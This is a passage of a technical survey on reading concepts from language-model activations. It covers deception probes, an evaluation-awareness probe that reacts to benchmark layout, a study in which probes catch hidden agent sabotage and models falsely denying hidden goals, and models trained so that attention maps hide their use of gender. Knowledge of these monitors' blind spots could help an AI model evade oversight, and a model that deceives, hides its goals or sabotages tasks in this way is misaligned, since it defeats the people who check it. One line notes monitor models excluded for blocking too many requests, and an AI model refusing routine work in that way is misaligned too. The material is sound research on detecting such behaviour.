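A set labelled "counterfactual" also fell in the 87–100% range. The probe trained on role-plays had the higher rate in every test. Gupta and colleagues concluded that these probes respond to role-play, false information or text about deception, and cannot distinguish lying from acting. They limited this conclusion to the two probes they tested.

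The translation and recital texts mostly passed even though both repeat somebody's lie, so a lie in the reply is not enough to set off the probes. This may be because a translator, unlike an actor, does not speak as the liar. Averaging may also have helped, since in the printed example the assistant introduces and explains the paraphrase in its own voice, and these honest tokens lower the average. A heatmap could distinguish the two explanations by showing whether the paraphrased sentence itself is bright.

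The alien's low rate could have a simpler cause. In the printed example, the alien names Russia as the largest country, which is true.

The peasant's replies offer some support for the probe trained on instructed pairs. It flagged nearly all the sarcasm and deliberate wrong answers but only 4% of the peasant's replies, many of which would also be false. A sarcastic speaker knows that the statement is false, whereas the peasant believes it. We would expect this pattern from a probe that detects statements the speaker knows to be false, whether or not the speaker intends to mislead. Such a probe would be useful, but a heatmap of its scores should not be captioned "deception".

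### The case for deception probes

Natarajan and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance (71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B), compared with 2.5% for the facts and 2.7% for the layer. They concluded that these probes capture an intention to deceive rather than the content of particular statements.

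They also trained seven control probes, using instruction pairs that described harmless behaviour that might be mistaken for deception, including joking, role-play and plain ignorance. Another sixteen pairs described kinds of deception, such as bluffing, forgery and white lies. When the researchers grouped the probes by how closely their scores agreed, the control probes formed their own cluster. They took this as a sign that the deception probes had detected something meaningful.

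This is evidence against the view that every deception probe merely detects role-play. But it doesn't show that the deception probes give low scores to honest role-play, and Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe with the standard instructions flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. Their result about instructions may also have another explanation. The choice of facts evidently matters little, but a system prompt sets a role and a tone as well as an intention, and the probe could be responding to any of them.

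Deception heatmaps may look quite different depending on which probe produced them. The standard probe had an AUROC of only 0.374 on questions about well-known facts from MASK, a benchmark in which models are under pressure to lie. It did worse than guessing because it tended to score honest replies above deceptive ones. A probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. Across ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues chose those probes after seeing the results, so the higher figure is an upper bound. They also built new test sets for the 16 kinds of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of them.

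One of their examples shows the difference token by token. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe marks the model's truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on outright lies marks it as honest. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may score truthful statements as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

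They also moved each probe's zero point by subtracting its median score on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and replies. A heatmap can use the same adjustment, so that white means "like an ordinary reply".

### Separating format from meaning

A control text works best when it changes one thing that normally accompanies the concept. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied this to probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. The benchmark questions are tests, but they also have the format of tests, with multiple-choice options and fixed layouts.

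Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, with texts of matched length, and then had another model rewrite ordinary chat messages in benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of the informal test questions. Rewriting the chat messages in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

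Some of the rewritten questions used as control texts accidentally contained answers, which hid part of the problem. Before Devbunova removed these, the probe flagged only 55–70% of the rewritten multiple-choice questions.

Training on all four combinations of format and purpose reduced the error on rewritten chat from 94.5% to 7.2%, and the new probe correctly classified all the informal test questions. This shows that a probe need not rely mainly on layout, but it doesn't show that this one had learned to identify tests by their purpose. It could have learned to recognise the sources of the texts instead, because the informal questions came from MuTual, a dialogue dataset used as a stand-in for conversational tests, while all the ordinary messages came from another collection.

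### Matched pairs, token by token

Most control texts use different words from the original, so a difference in score could still come from the vocabulary. Matched pairs remove that possibility at the tokens where the words are the same.

Bajwa and Poesio used the instructed-pair design on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one pair, one system prompt describes an honest AI assistant and the other a deceptive one. The user asks for a fact, and both replies are "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". They analysed only the reply tokens. For a held-out pair, they coloured each reply token red for deceptive or blue for honest and printed the two versions one above the other. Since the tokens are identical, any difference in colour must come from the context.

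They also tested their probes on 27 pairs from a dataset called AI Liar. In one pair, a salesperson AI assures a customer with an allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton. The reply is the same in both versions, but the system prompt makes it true in one and false in the other. A detector that used only the words of the reply would score exactly 0.5 here. The best probe reached 0.992, so these probes clearly depend on context. On the role-plays, where honest and deceptive characters use different words, the best result was only 0.706.

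But the context contains more than deception. In the training pairs, attention could carry the word "deceptive" from the system prompt to the reply. In the T-shirt example, the deceptive version also includes a statement that the model badly needs a reward and will get one for making the sale. A probe that detects pressure or temptation might separate the two versions just as well.

### "Feeling calm" and "not feeling calm"

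Negation is a simple way to test whether a probe responds to a word or to the state the word describes. Sofroniew and colleagues compared prompts in which a user says they feel an emotion with prompts in which the user says they don't. At the emotion word, the probe's scores in the early layers were positive and similar in both cases. By the late layers, the score had fallen nearly to zero in the negated prompts but was still strongly positive in the others.

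At "now", the end of the user's statement, the two versions already differed in the early layers. But at the colon before the assistant's reply, the emotion and the difference between the versions appeared only in later layers. A single row or column of the grid would have left out much of this.

A raw heatmap of "I am not feeling calm" would have a bright patch for "calm" in its early layers. The patch correctly reflects the word but doesn't reliably show how the user feels. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the early layers as representing the emotional tone of words regardless of context, and the later layers as combining that tone with the rest of the text.

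They also tested the reverse case, where an emotion should register at a word that doesn't name it. In 16 scenarios, two people felt different emotions, and a later sentence referred back to both people. At a reference such as "her", the score for that person's emotion was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the score for the other person's emotion stayed low. Since "her" has no emotional tone of its own, the model must have retrieved the emotion from earlier in the text.

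### Plotting the difference between twins

With a matched pair, the most useful plot is usually the difference between the two sets of scores:

D(t, l) = v(l)·h₁(t, l) − v(l)·h₂(t, l)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations from the two texts, and v(l) is the concept vector for layer l. Anything that contributes equally to both scores cancels, including the probe's constant b, the average activation and most of the first-token stripe.

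Suppose that "calm" scores 6 in an early layer in both versions. In a late layer, it scores 5 when the user feels calm and 0 when the user does not. The raw map of the negated text is brightest in the early layer. The difference between the two versions is 0 in the early layer and 5 in the late layer, so the difference plot shows where the negation changes the score.

The texts must line up token by token. Replacing one token with another keeps them aligned, as with "1" and "8" in the Tylenol dose. Adding "not" shifts everything after it by one place, so a better pair is "I am not calm" and "I am truly calm", provided that "not" and "truly" are single tokens. Before the first token that differs, D should be zero in every layer, apart from rounding, because later tokens cannot affect earlier positions. Any colour there points to an error in the alignment or the code.

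Sofroniew and colleagues made such a plot for a user who has been married for ten years and says that things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately. The rest of the prompt, about an anniversary party, is identical. The difference in the "happy" score was largest in the early layers at the word that changes. Over the description of the party, it almost disappeared from the early layers but persisted in the late ones, and it was very pronounced just before the assistant's reply. This persistence is good evidence that context affects the score, because the party is described in the same words both times.

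The researcher should still print the two raw maps, because a difference of 3 could come from scores of 8 and 5 or 1 and −2. Averaging D over many pairs reduces the influence of accidental details in any one pair, and the permutation test described earlier can then show which patches are larger than chance would produce.

A difference plot also includes unwanted effects of the changed word, which a second pair of texts can help to separate out. For example, changing 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg makes the dose dangerous but also changes a digit. A researcher could make the same change in a harmless sentence about walking 1,000 or 8,000 steps. If the "terrified" score rises there too, the digit causes part of the original rise, and subtracting the second difference from the first removes that part. For a deception probe, the second pair could compare a sarcastic persona with a sincere one.

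### What word counts can do

When a matched pair isn't available, a text-only classifier shows how much of a probe's success the words can explain. Researchers usually use TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to words that occur in most texts. They then train a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each word. The classifier uses no activations, and it doesn't account for word order unless the researcher also counts pairs of neighbouring words.

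*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns the comparison into a rule:

what the activations add = the probe's best accuracy − the strongest baseline's accuracy

If a probe reaches 90% accuracy and a word counter reaches 86%, the activations have added 4 points, even if the probe beats always guessing the more common class by 30. As with any heatmap, researchers should choose the probe's best layer on separate data.

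A fair comparison also needs a strong baseline. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains its text classifiers on the same data splits as its probes for unsafe prompts. The classifiers use single words, pairs of words, sequences of three to five characters, or prompt length alone, and the paper compares the probes with the best of them, the character classifier. A baseline's performance also depends on the amount of training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.904 on toxic text with about 5,000 labelled examples but only 0.836 with 500.

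Word counts often do almost as well as probes. In the same paper, they scored 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, where slurs and stock phrases are strong clues. They did worse on sentiment, where "not bad" is praise despite containing "bad". In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word counter applied to the replies of Gemma-3-12B scored within 0.01 to 0.03 of the activation probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. A heatmap of sycophancy in Gemma might therefore show little more than where flattering phrases occur.

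Other probes have a clearer advantage over text baselines. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that its probe did significantly better than its best text classifier on new kinds of conversation. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used probes to identify the type of each step in a model's reasoning, and they did better overall than word counts in all three models. Word counts did slightly better on one measure for steps that break a problem into parts, because models use standard phrases in those steps.

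When the gap is narrow, the probe's score gives no good reason to prefer the more interesting explanation. But a narrow gap doesn't prove that the probe relies on words, since the probe and the classifier could reach similar scores in different ways.

The embedding layer is a stronger baseline than word counts. A word-count classifier has no learned weight for a word missing from its training texts. A probe on static embeddings can still score a missing word like "fib" much as it scores "lie", because their vectors are probably similar. Researchers can include this layer as the bottom row of the heatmap to compare it with the rows above.

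### When another model reads the transcript

A probe that beats a word counter or the embedding layer may still detect only what a careful reader would find in the text. The strictest text-only baseline is therefore another language model that reads the transcript and scores it.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with probes trained on about 153,000 transcripts. The goal was to detect statements that a model believes to be false, leaving aside the harder question of whether it intends to deceive. After each action by an AI agent, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", followed by the answer "Yes" or "No". They scored the action by the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers. Taking the difference removes effects specific to the transcript, much as a difference plot does.

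The probes detected hidden sabotage with an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another. The best monitors, models that read only the agent's actions, reached 0.977 and 0.976. The probes take far less compute to run, so they would be useful for monitoring even if they only matched these scores. But a gap of 0.01 or less is weak evidence about what the activations contain. The monitors did not see the agent's system prompt or reasoning, while the activations may contain traces of its instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues also left monitors such as Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main chart because they blocked too many requests, and a stronger monitor might close the gap.

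A second experiment gives much better evidence, because no reader could tell the lies from the true statements by reading the transcripts. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models with different hidden goals. Both denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but the probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

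The two models had different training, so their activations could differ for reasons unrelated to lying. Another test by the same researchers makes that explanation less likely. They kept the model the same and varied the goal in the transcript, and the probes distinguished the model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

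## Repeating the reading on other datasets

Control texts test rival explanations that the researcher has already thought of. Other datasets can reveal new ones, because a direction may respond to one thing in the texts used to name it and to something else in other texts. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this and introduced the term "interpretability illusion".

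### Three meanings for one neuron

They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from the question-answering dataset QNLI, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For each sentence they kept one vector of 768 numbers, the final-layer activation at a marker token that BERT places before the text. In this study, a neuron is one of those 768 entries.

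For each neuron they chose, the researchers sorted a dataset's sentences by the neuron's activation and read the ten with the highest values. They did the same for random directions, sorting by the dot product with each direction.

On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On QNLI, they included sentences about a football stadium, an air battle and a rock band, each opening with a date. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Anyone who had seen only one of these lists would have found a clear pattern in it and named the neuron after that pattern.

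To check whether such patterns were real, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from the top of a ranking or from a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The top sentences had something in common, but random directions gave patterns as often as neurons did, so a coherent list is not evidence that a direction has a special role in the model. The patterns also changed with the dataset. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, even after the researchers merged equivalent descriptions. That average comes from few neurons, since 25 sets can cover at most six neurons in all four datasets.

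### Local, global and dataset-level concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways activation space can represent a concept. For example, suppose activations have two entries, x and y, and the concept is "music". The Quora questions all lie near y = 0 and the novels near y = 20.

- Music is a global concept if its share of the sentences rises with x everywhere, for example from 10% at x = 1 to 20% at x = 2 and 30% at x = 3, in both datasets.
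- It is a dataset-level concept if its share rises this way among the questions but stays at 5% for every x among the novels.
- It is a local concept if the music sentences form a clump around (3, 0). No direction leads to steadily more music, because any path that reaches the clump soon leaves it.

Suppose the questions about music form a clump at x = 3 and no other question has an x that high. The ten questions with the highest x will then all be about music, but only because that clump lies at the edge of the dataset. In the novels, the edge may be a clump at (3, 20) of sentences about people reaching into their pockets, and those sentences would then top the list. Both lists look coherent and both score 3, although x measures neither theme.

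BERT's activations fit this picture. A linear classifier could use them to tell the four datasets apart with high accuracy, so the datasets do occupy different regions. Top sentences that shared a pattern also tended to be closer to one another, relative to their nearest neighbours, than those that did not, though the effect was small. Unusual sentences did not explain the illusion. The most distant 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of the top places, but the illusion persisted without them.

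A larger test used single tokens as stand-ins for concepts. It divided each dataset into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a token became steadily more common or steadily less common from the lowest group to the highest. A random order would pass 1.7% of the time. Within a single dataset, 22.7% to 29.6% of neuron-token pairs passed, but only 1.9% passed in all four datasets, which is fewer than one in ten of the trends found in any single dataset.

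Even 1.9% is far more than chance would produce in four datasets at once, so BERT has some global directions. Some other trends reversed between the novels and QNLI: 7.4% of the combinations had a steady trend in both, but only 5.9% had the same trend.

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tried to avoid the illusion by taking top examples from the Pile, a mixture of code, books, academic writing and other text. Each set of examples came from at least two of the Pile's component collections. They acknowledged that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text. Ranking each dataset separately avoids this problem.

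### A probe that reverses during a conversation

Most probe heatmaps use a direction learned from labelled examples, so the BERT result does not apply to them directly. But those examples also come from a particular dataset. Zou and colleagues derived their honesty vector from short factual statements and applied it to replies about homework and a killing. If such a direction is only dataset-level, the heatmap of the new text will be just as colourful, but its colours will not have their original meaning.

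The meaning can even change within one transcript. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe for factuality on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They used yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, gave each one both answers, and scored the activation at the answer. They then calculated

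margin = Σ [score(correct answer) − score(wrong answer)]

over a set of questions. A negative margin means that the probe tends to score the wrong answers higher.

The margin became negative after a short exchange where the user declares "opposite day" and the model gives reversed answers. This probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers trained another on data that included opposite-day examples. They tested it during a conversation about whether the model is conscious and another where the model praises the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same on general science questions but became negative on questions about the topic of the conversation.

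A factuality heatmap of the chakra conversation could therefore score statements about sound in a vacuum correctly and statements about chakras incorrectly, so checking it with a few science questions would not reveal the problem. In a scripted argument between two models about consciousness, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play rather than changes in belief. They tested only a few conversations, and the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, showed little change.

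### Early or middle layers for emotion

Two papers disagreed about where language models represent emotions. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) found them in the early layers of Llama models, using tweets with six emotion labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best probe reached 87% accuracy at layer 0, the first in the paper's numbering. It used the mean, maximum and minimum of each entry in the activation vectors, taken over all the tokens. The best probe that used only the last token reached 69%, at layer 4.

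Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, found emotions in the middle layers of ten models from five families. They gave each model short accounts of emotional events, instructed it to name the emotion, and probed the last token. They kept only the examples the model classified correctly. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy stopped rising at about layer 10 of 16. Copying the output of attention layers from one example to another also changed the emotion the model named, but only when they copied from the middle layers.

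Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, attribute the conflict to the datasets and prompts. They trained last-token probes on both kinds of text, with and without an instruction to identify the emotion. For Llama 3.1 8B, with layers numbered 0 to 31, they found:

| Text | Instruction | Highest accuracy | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | No | 57% | Layers 3 to 7 |
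| Tweets | Yes | 81% | Layers 25 to 27 |
| Accounts of events | No | 73% | Layers 16 to 18, after little change from layer 6 |
| Accounts of events | Yes | 81% | From layer 15 onward |

A single model gave both earlier results. Probe performance peaked in the early layers for tweets without an instruction and levelled off in the middle layers for accounts of events with one. Maheswaran and Desarkar suggest that a model keeps and strengthens information about the emotion when it must name the emotion next, while in other cases later layers may replace it with information needed to predict the next word. Tak and colleagues had reported that their result did not depend on the prompt, but the changes they list (format, wording, structure and number of examples) do not include removing the instruction.

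This explanation is probably incomplete. Maheswaran and Desarkar also tried a longer instruction with the same intent, and accuracy on tweets peaked at 58% in layers 5 to 9, much as it did with no instruction. They used the last token throughout, so they did not test the effect of combining tokens. In the first layer, an average over all the tokens can include information from emotion words that has not yet reached the last token.

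The pattern across layers also depends on the model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applied the same method to two models. Gemma-4-E4B encoded pleasantness strongly in its early layers and much less in later ones, while in Apertus-8B it appeared only at middle depths. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) tested five depths and found the highest accuracy halfway through LLaMA 3.2-3B but three quarters of the way through Qwen3-4B.

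An early peak may also have little to do with emotion. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), some early-layer probes were very accurate but did poorly on later layers, and the paper suggests these probes relied on cues such as sentence length. Sometimes accuracy hardly peaks. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) selected layer 11 for its emotion probe, which beat a word-count classifier by 63.6% to 54.6%, but accuracy was similar from layer 8 to layer 17.

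### Readings that carry over

Emotion directions can transfer well between datasets, despite the disagreement about layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar took emotion vectors from scenarios written by a language model and used them to decide which of two texts from another dataset expressed the emotion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors identified the correct text 76% to 97% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On tweets, they did at least as well as vectors made from the tweets themselves for four of the five emotions tested. These figures use the best layer in each case, so they somewhat overstate the accuracy.

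Probes for grammatical correctness also generalize to grammatical phenomena they weren't trained on. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), excluding cases where the training and test sentences covered the same phenomenon lowered the proportion of successful probes by only 2% to 4% on average.

Other readings transfer only at some layers or for some concepts. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trained probes on stories about real things to read the direction of cause and effect in Qwen2.5-7B. At layer 24, the probe scored 0.844 to 0.913 on prompts with nonsense words, but at earlier layers its direction depended on words specific to the stories. The rows of one heatmap may therefore need different labels. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, pleasantness was readable with stories written by either Gemma or Apertus. The reading of arousal, the intensity of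 an emotion, correlated with human ratings at up to 0.45 with Gemma's stories but below 0.21 with Apertus's.

### Sparse autoencoder latents and small changes of wording

Researchers usually name the latents of sparse autoencoders from their top examples, as with BERT's neurons. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether latents are also active on new texts of the same kind. They gave a language model 15 examples that activated a latent and had it write ten similar ones. Most latents were reliably active on the new texts, but of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on half of them or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

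Bad imitations do not explain the failures. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its original examples, compared with 83% of real examples. The researchers had excluded latents that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples, so such failures may be more common than the results suggest. A dark cell in a latent's heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

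In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) made a smaller change, replacing one word of a text with a synonym. The sets of most active latents before and after the change overlapped by only 66% to 73%. Yet none of the individual latents they had selected, including the most active ones, switched on or off. A heatmap of one strongly active latent would probably change little after such a replacement, but a list of all the concepts active in a sentence would be less stable.

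Replacements chosen to disrupt the latents did much more damage. Ordinary linear probes on the language model's activations were far less affected, and their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. These probes detected broad properties, such as whether a headline was about business, which is easier than preserving a whole set of latents.

### When to withdraw a label

A researcher who wants to name a direction should first write down the label and what it predicts about new texts. It helps to start from varied examples. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) has an AI agent build a direction from 25 matched pairs, with sentence structure and subject varying from pair to pair. The researcher can then test the direction on three kinds of new data:

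- Labelled texts from a different source, with another vocabulary and format.
- Labelled examples that resemble the transcript in topic, length and prompt. For a long conversation, they should include questions about its subject, asked at several points.
- Ordinary text from several sources, with a separate list of top-scoring passages for each.

The researcher should keep the probe's direction, layer, token position, subtracted mean and threshold fixed across datasets. Retraining the probe on each dataset would only test whether the concept is decodable in that dataset. They should also change the text and the prompt separately, to see which affects the result.

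Each dataset needs its own result, because an average can hide a dataset where the probe does worse than guessing, as the standard deception probe did on MASK. For example, AUROCs of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40 average 0.81. With 100 examples of each class, the standard error of the AUROC at chance is about 0.04, so a result below about 0.58 is not clearly better than guessing.

| Result | What to do with the label |
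|---|---|
| The direction works on every dataset, including texts like the transcript | Keep it |
| It works on texts like the transcript but not on some others | Restrict it to the kinds of text where it works |
| It is near chance or reversed on texts like the transcript | Withdraw it for this heatmap |
| It fails there, but a newly trained probe succeeds | Withdraw it, and test the new direction in the same way |
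| Top passages from other sources share a different theme | Withdraw it unless a broader label predicts both themes on new texts |

Claims about layers need a separate check. If adding an instruction to the prompt moves the best layer from 5 to 26, the caption should state the prompt or leave out the layer.

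## What attention maps taught about highlighted tokens

Even when a direction measures the right concept on every dataset, readers can misjudge which words the score concerns, because they naturally assume that a bright cell describes the word beneath it. Researchers argued over much the same assumption from 2019 onward, when the usual way to explain a prediction was an attention map that highlighted the most heavily weighted words.

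Most of the models in that argument were simpler than today's. A recurrent network read the text word by word, carrying a running state along, usually once in each direction (a BiLSTM). This left one vector h at each word. A single attention layer then gave each vector a weight α, and the prediction depended only on the weighted average:

α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

If "waste" had the highest weight in a film review that the model classed as negative, people took the word to be the reason.

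### Shuffled and adversarial weights

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether words with high attention weights also matter by other measures, and whether different weights lead to different predictions. Both should be true if that reading is right. The tasks included film reviews, news topics, medical records and question answering.

For the first test, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the prediction changes when one word is removed. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and only about 0.1 on messages about hockey and baseball. In a simpler model, where each vector depended only on its own word, the IMDb figure was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected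 that the recurrent network caused the difference, because it mixes words together before attention weights them.

For the second test, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and left the vectors unchanged. In many texts one word had a very high weight, yet shuffling hardly changed the output. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of the original. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", the adversarial ones highlighted "was", and the output was 0.01 with both. Diabetes diagnoses were an exception. When the model had found diabetes, moving the weights did change the prediction, probably because it depended on a few telltale words.

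Such weights are unsurprising, because different weights can give the same average. If three positions contribute 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) all give 2. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that infinitely many sets of weights can produce exactly the same output once a text has more tokens than an attention head's vectors have entries (64 in BERT).

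### Removing the highlighted positions

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, gave attention an easier test. They asked only whether the weights identify which vectors matter to the prediction, not how those vectors relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The models classified questions by topic and predicted the star ratings of reviews.

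In one group of models, the final attention layer weighted whole sentences. In roughly 8% to 12% of documents, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the prediction but removing a random sentence did not. In 84% to 90%, neither removal changed it. This is partly because documents often repeat their evidence, but most had ten sentences or fewer, which left limited room for repetition.

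Serrano and Smith then removed positions one after another, from the highest attention weight down, until the prediction changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by gradients usually needed fewer than ranking by attention. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did.

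The amount of mixing made a large difference. Models with a recurrent network over the whole text often kept their prediction until the researchers had removed a large share of the positions. Predictions changed sooner when each vector could draw on only two neighbours on either side, and sooner still with no mixing. Without mixing, attention was generally as good a guide as gradients. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) supports the same explanation, because it found that attention correlates better with the importance of the mixed vectors than with the importance of the input words.

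### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the adversarial weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, so no actual model had produced the alternatives. They had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, which left a great deal of freedom because an average IMDb review has 179 weights that together determine a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may be one explanation among several, so finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

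They proposed four tests. In the first, they gave every word the same weight. On news topics this hardly mattered (an F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960), so those datasets could not be used to settle whether attention explains anything. In the second, they retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights varied between runs. The weights varied little on one sentiment dataset, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that the adversarial weights looked less remarkable.

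The third test gave the weights to a much simpler model that saw each word in isolation. If attention weights were arbitrary, they should not help it. The fourth trained a complete adversarial model to match the original's predictions while using different attention, and the researchers tried its weights in the simple model too:

| Weights used by the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
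|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four datasets, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversarial weights were much worse on three of them. But adversarial models with moderately different attention still predicted as well as the originals. Their attention generally could not differ from the original as much as it did in Jain and Wallace's search without changing the predictions.

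The result may depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train such adversaries to produce different attention in question answering and in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Jain and Wallace were right that a highlighted word need not be responsible for the prediction, but the learned weights are not meaningless just because other weights are possible, as Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out. Serrano and Smith's description of attention as a noisy predictor of importance fits both sets of results.

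### Models trained to show misleading attention

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, avoided the objection about hand-made weights by training models to produce misleading ones. They chose words that the model should appear to ignore and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention on those words)

The penalty is zero when the words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 100%. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

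One task was to tell physicians from surgeons by their biographies, in a dataset where most surgeons were men and most physicians were women. A BiLSTM reached 96.4% accuracy with gendered words such as "she" and "Mr" in the text and 93.3% without them. After ordinary training, the model put 50.3% of its attention on those words. With the penalty, that share fell to 0.08% but accuracy stayed at 96.4%, so the model was almost certainly still using gender.

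A second task shows how this is possible. The model had to predict a person's gender, which the researchers had labelled using the pronouns in the text. With the pronouns removed, a BiLSTM reached only 63.3% accuracy. The penalised model gave the pronouns almost no attention and still scored 100%. Even when the researchers set the pronouns' attention weights to zero after training, the model was right more than 99% of the time, because the recurrent network had already copied the information to neighbouring positions.

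A model with no recurrent network could not do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had kept its accuracy during training by lengthening the pronouns' vectors, which worked because a weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2.

The method did not always work. When the task was to judge a film review followed by an irrelevant sentence, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, although BERT's stayed above 90%. The experiments show that low attention to a word is poor evidence that a model ignores it, but because they involve deliberate manipulation, they do not show how often ordinary training hides a word's influence.

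### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations may produce plausible reasons for another model's decisions, but those reasons may not be faithful.

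In a small study of plausibility, Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students predictions from the physician-and-surgeon models, with words highlighted according to attention, and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender. They also rated how well the highlights captured the reasons for the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. Ordinary attention scored 3.00 and manipulated attention scored 2.67.

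Highlights from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's scored only 1.00, because they usually fell on a single uninformative word. The manipulated maps were also misleading, but they highlighted words a person would expect to matter, such as "medicine". The students could judge only whether the highlighted words suited the task. Someone who had never seen the model could also highlight suitable words, so the students' agreement is weak evidence about the model. Readers are also less likely to test a map that matches their expectations, because they have no reason to look for a mistake.

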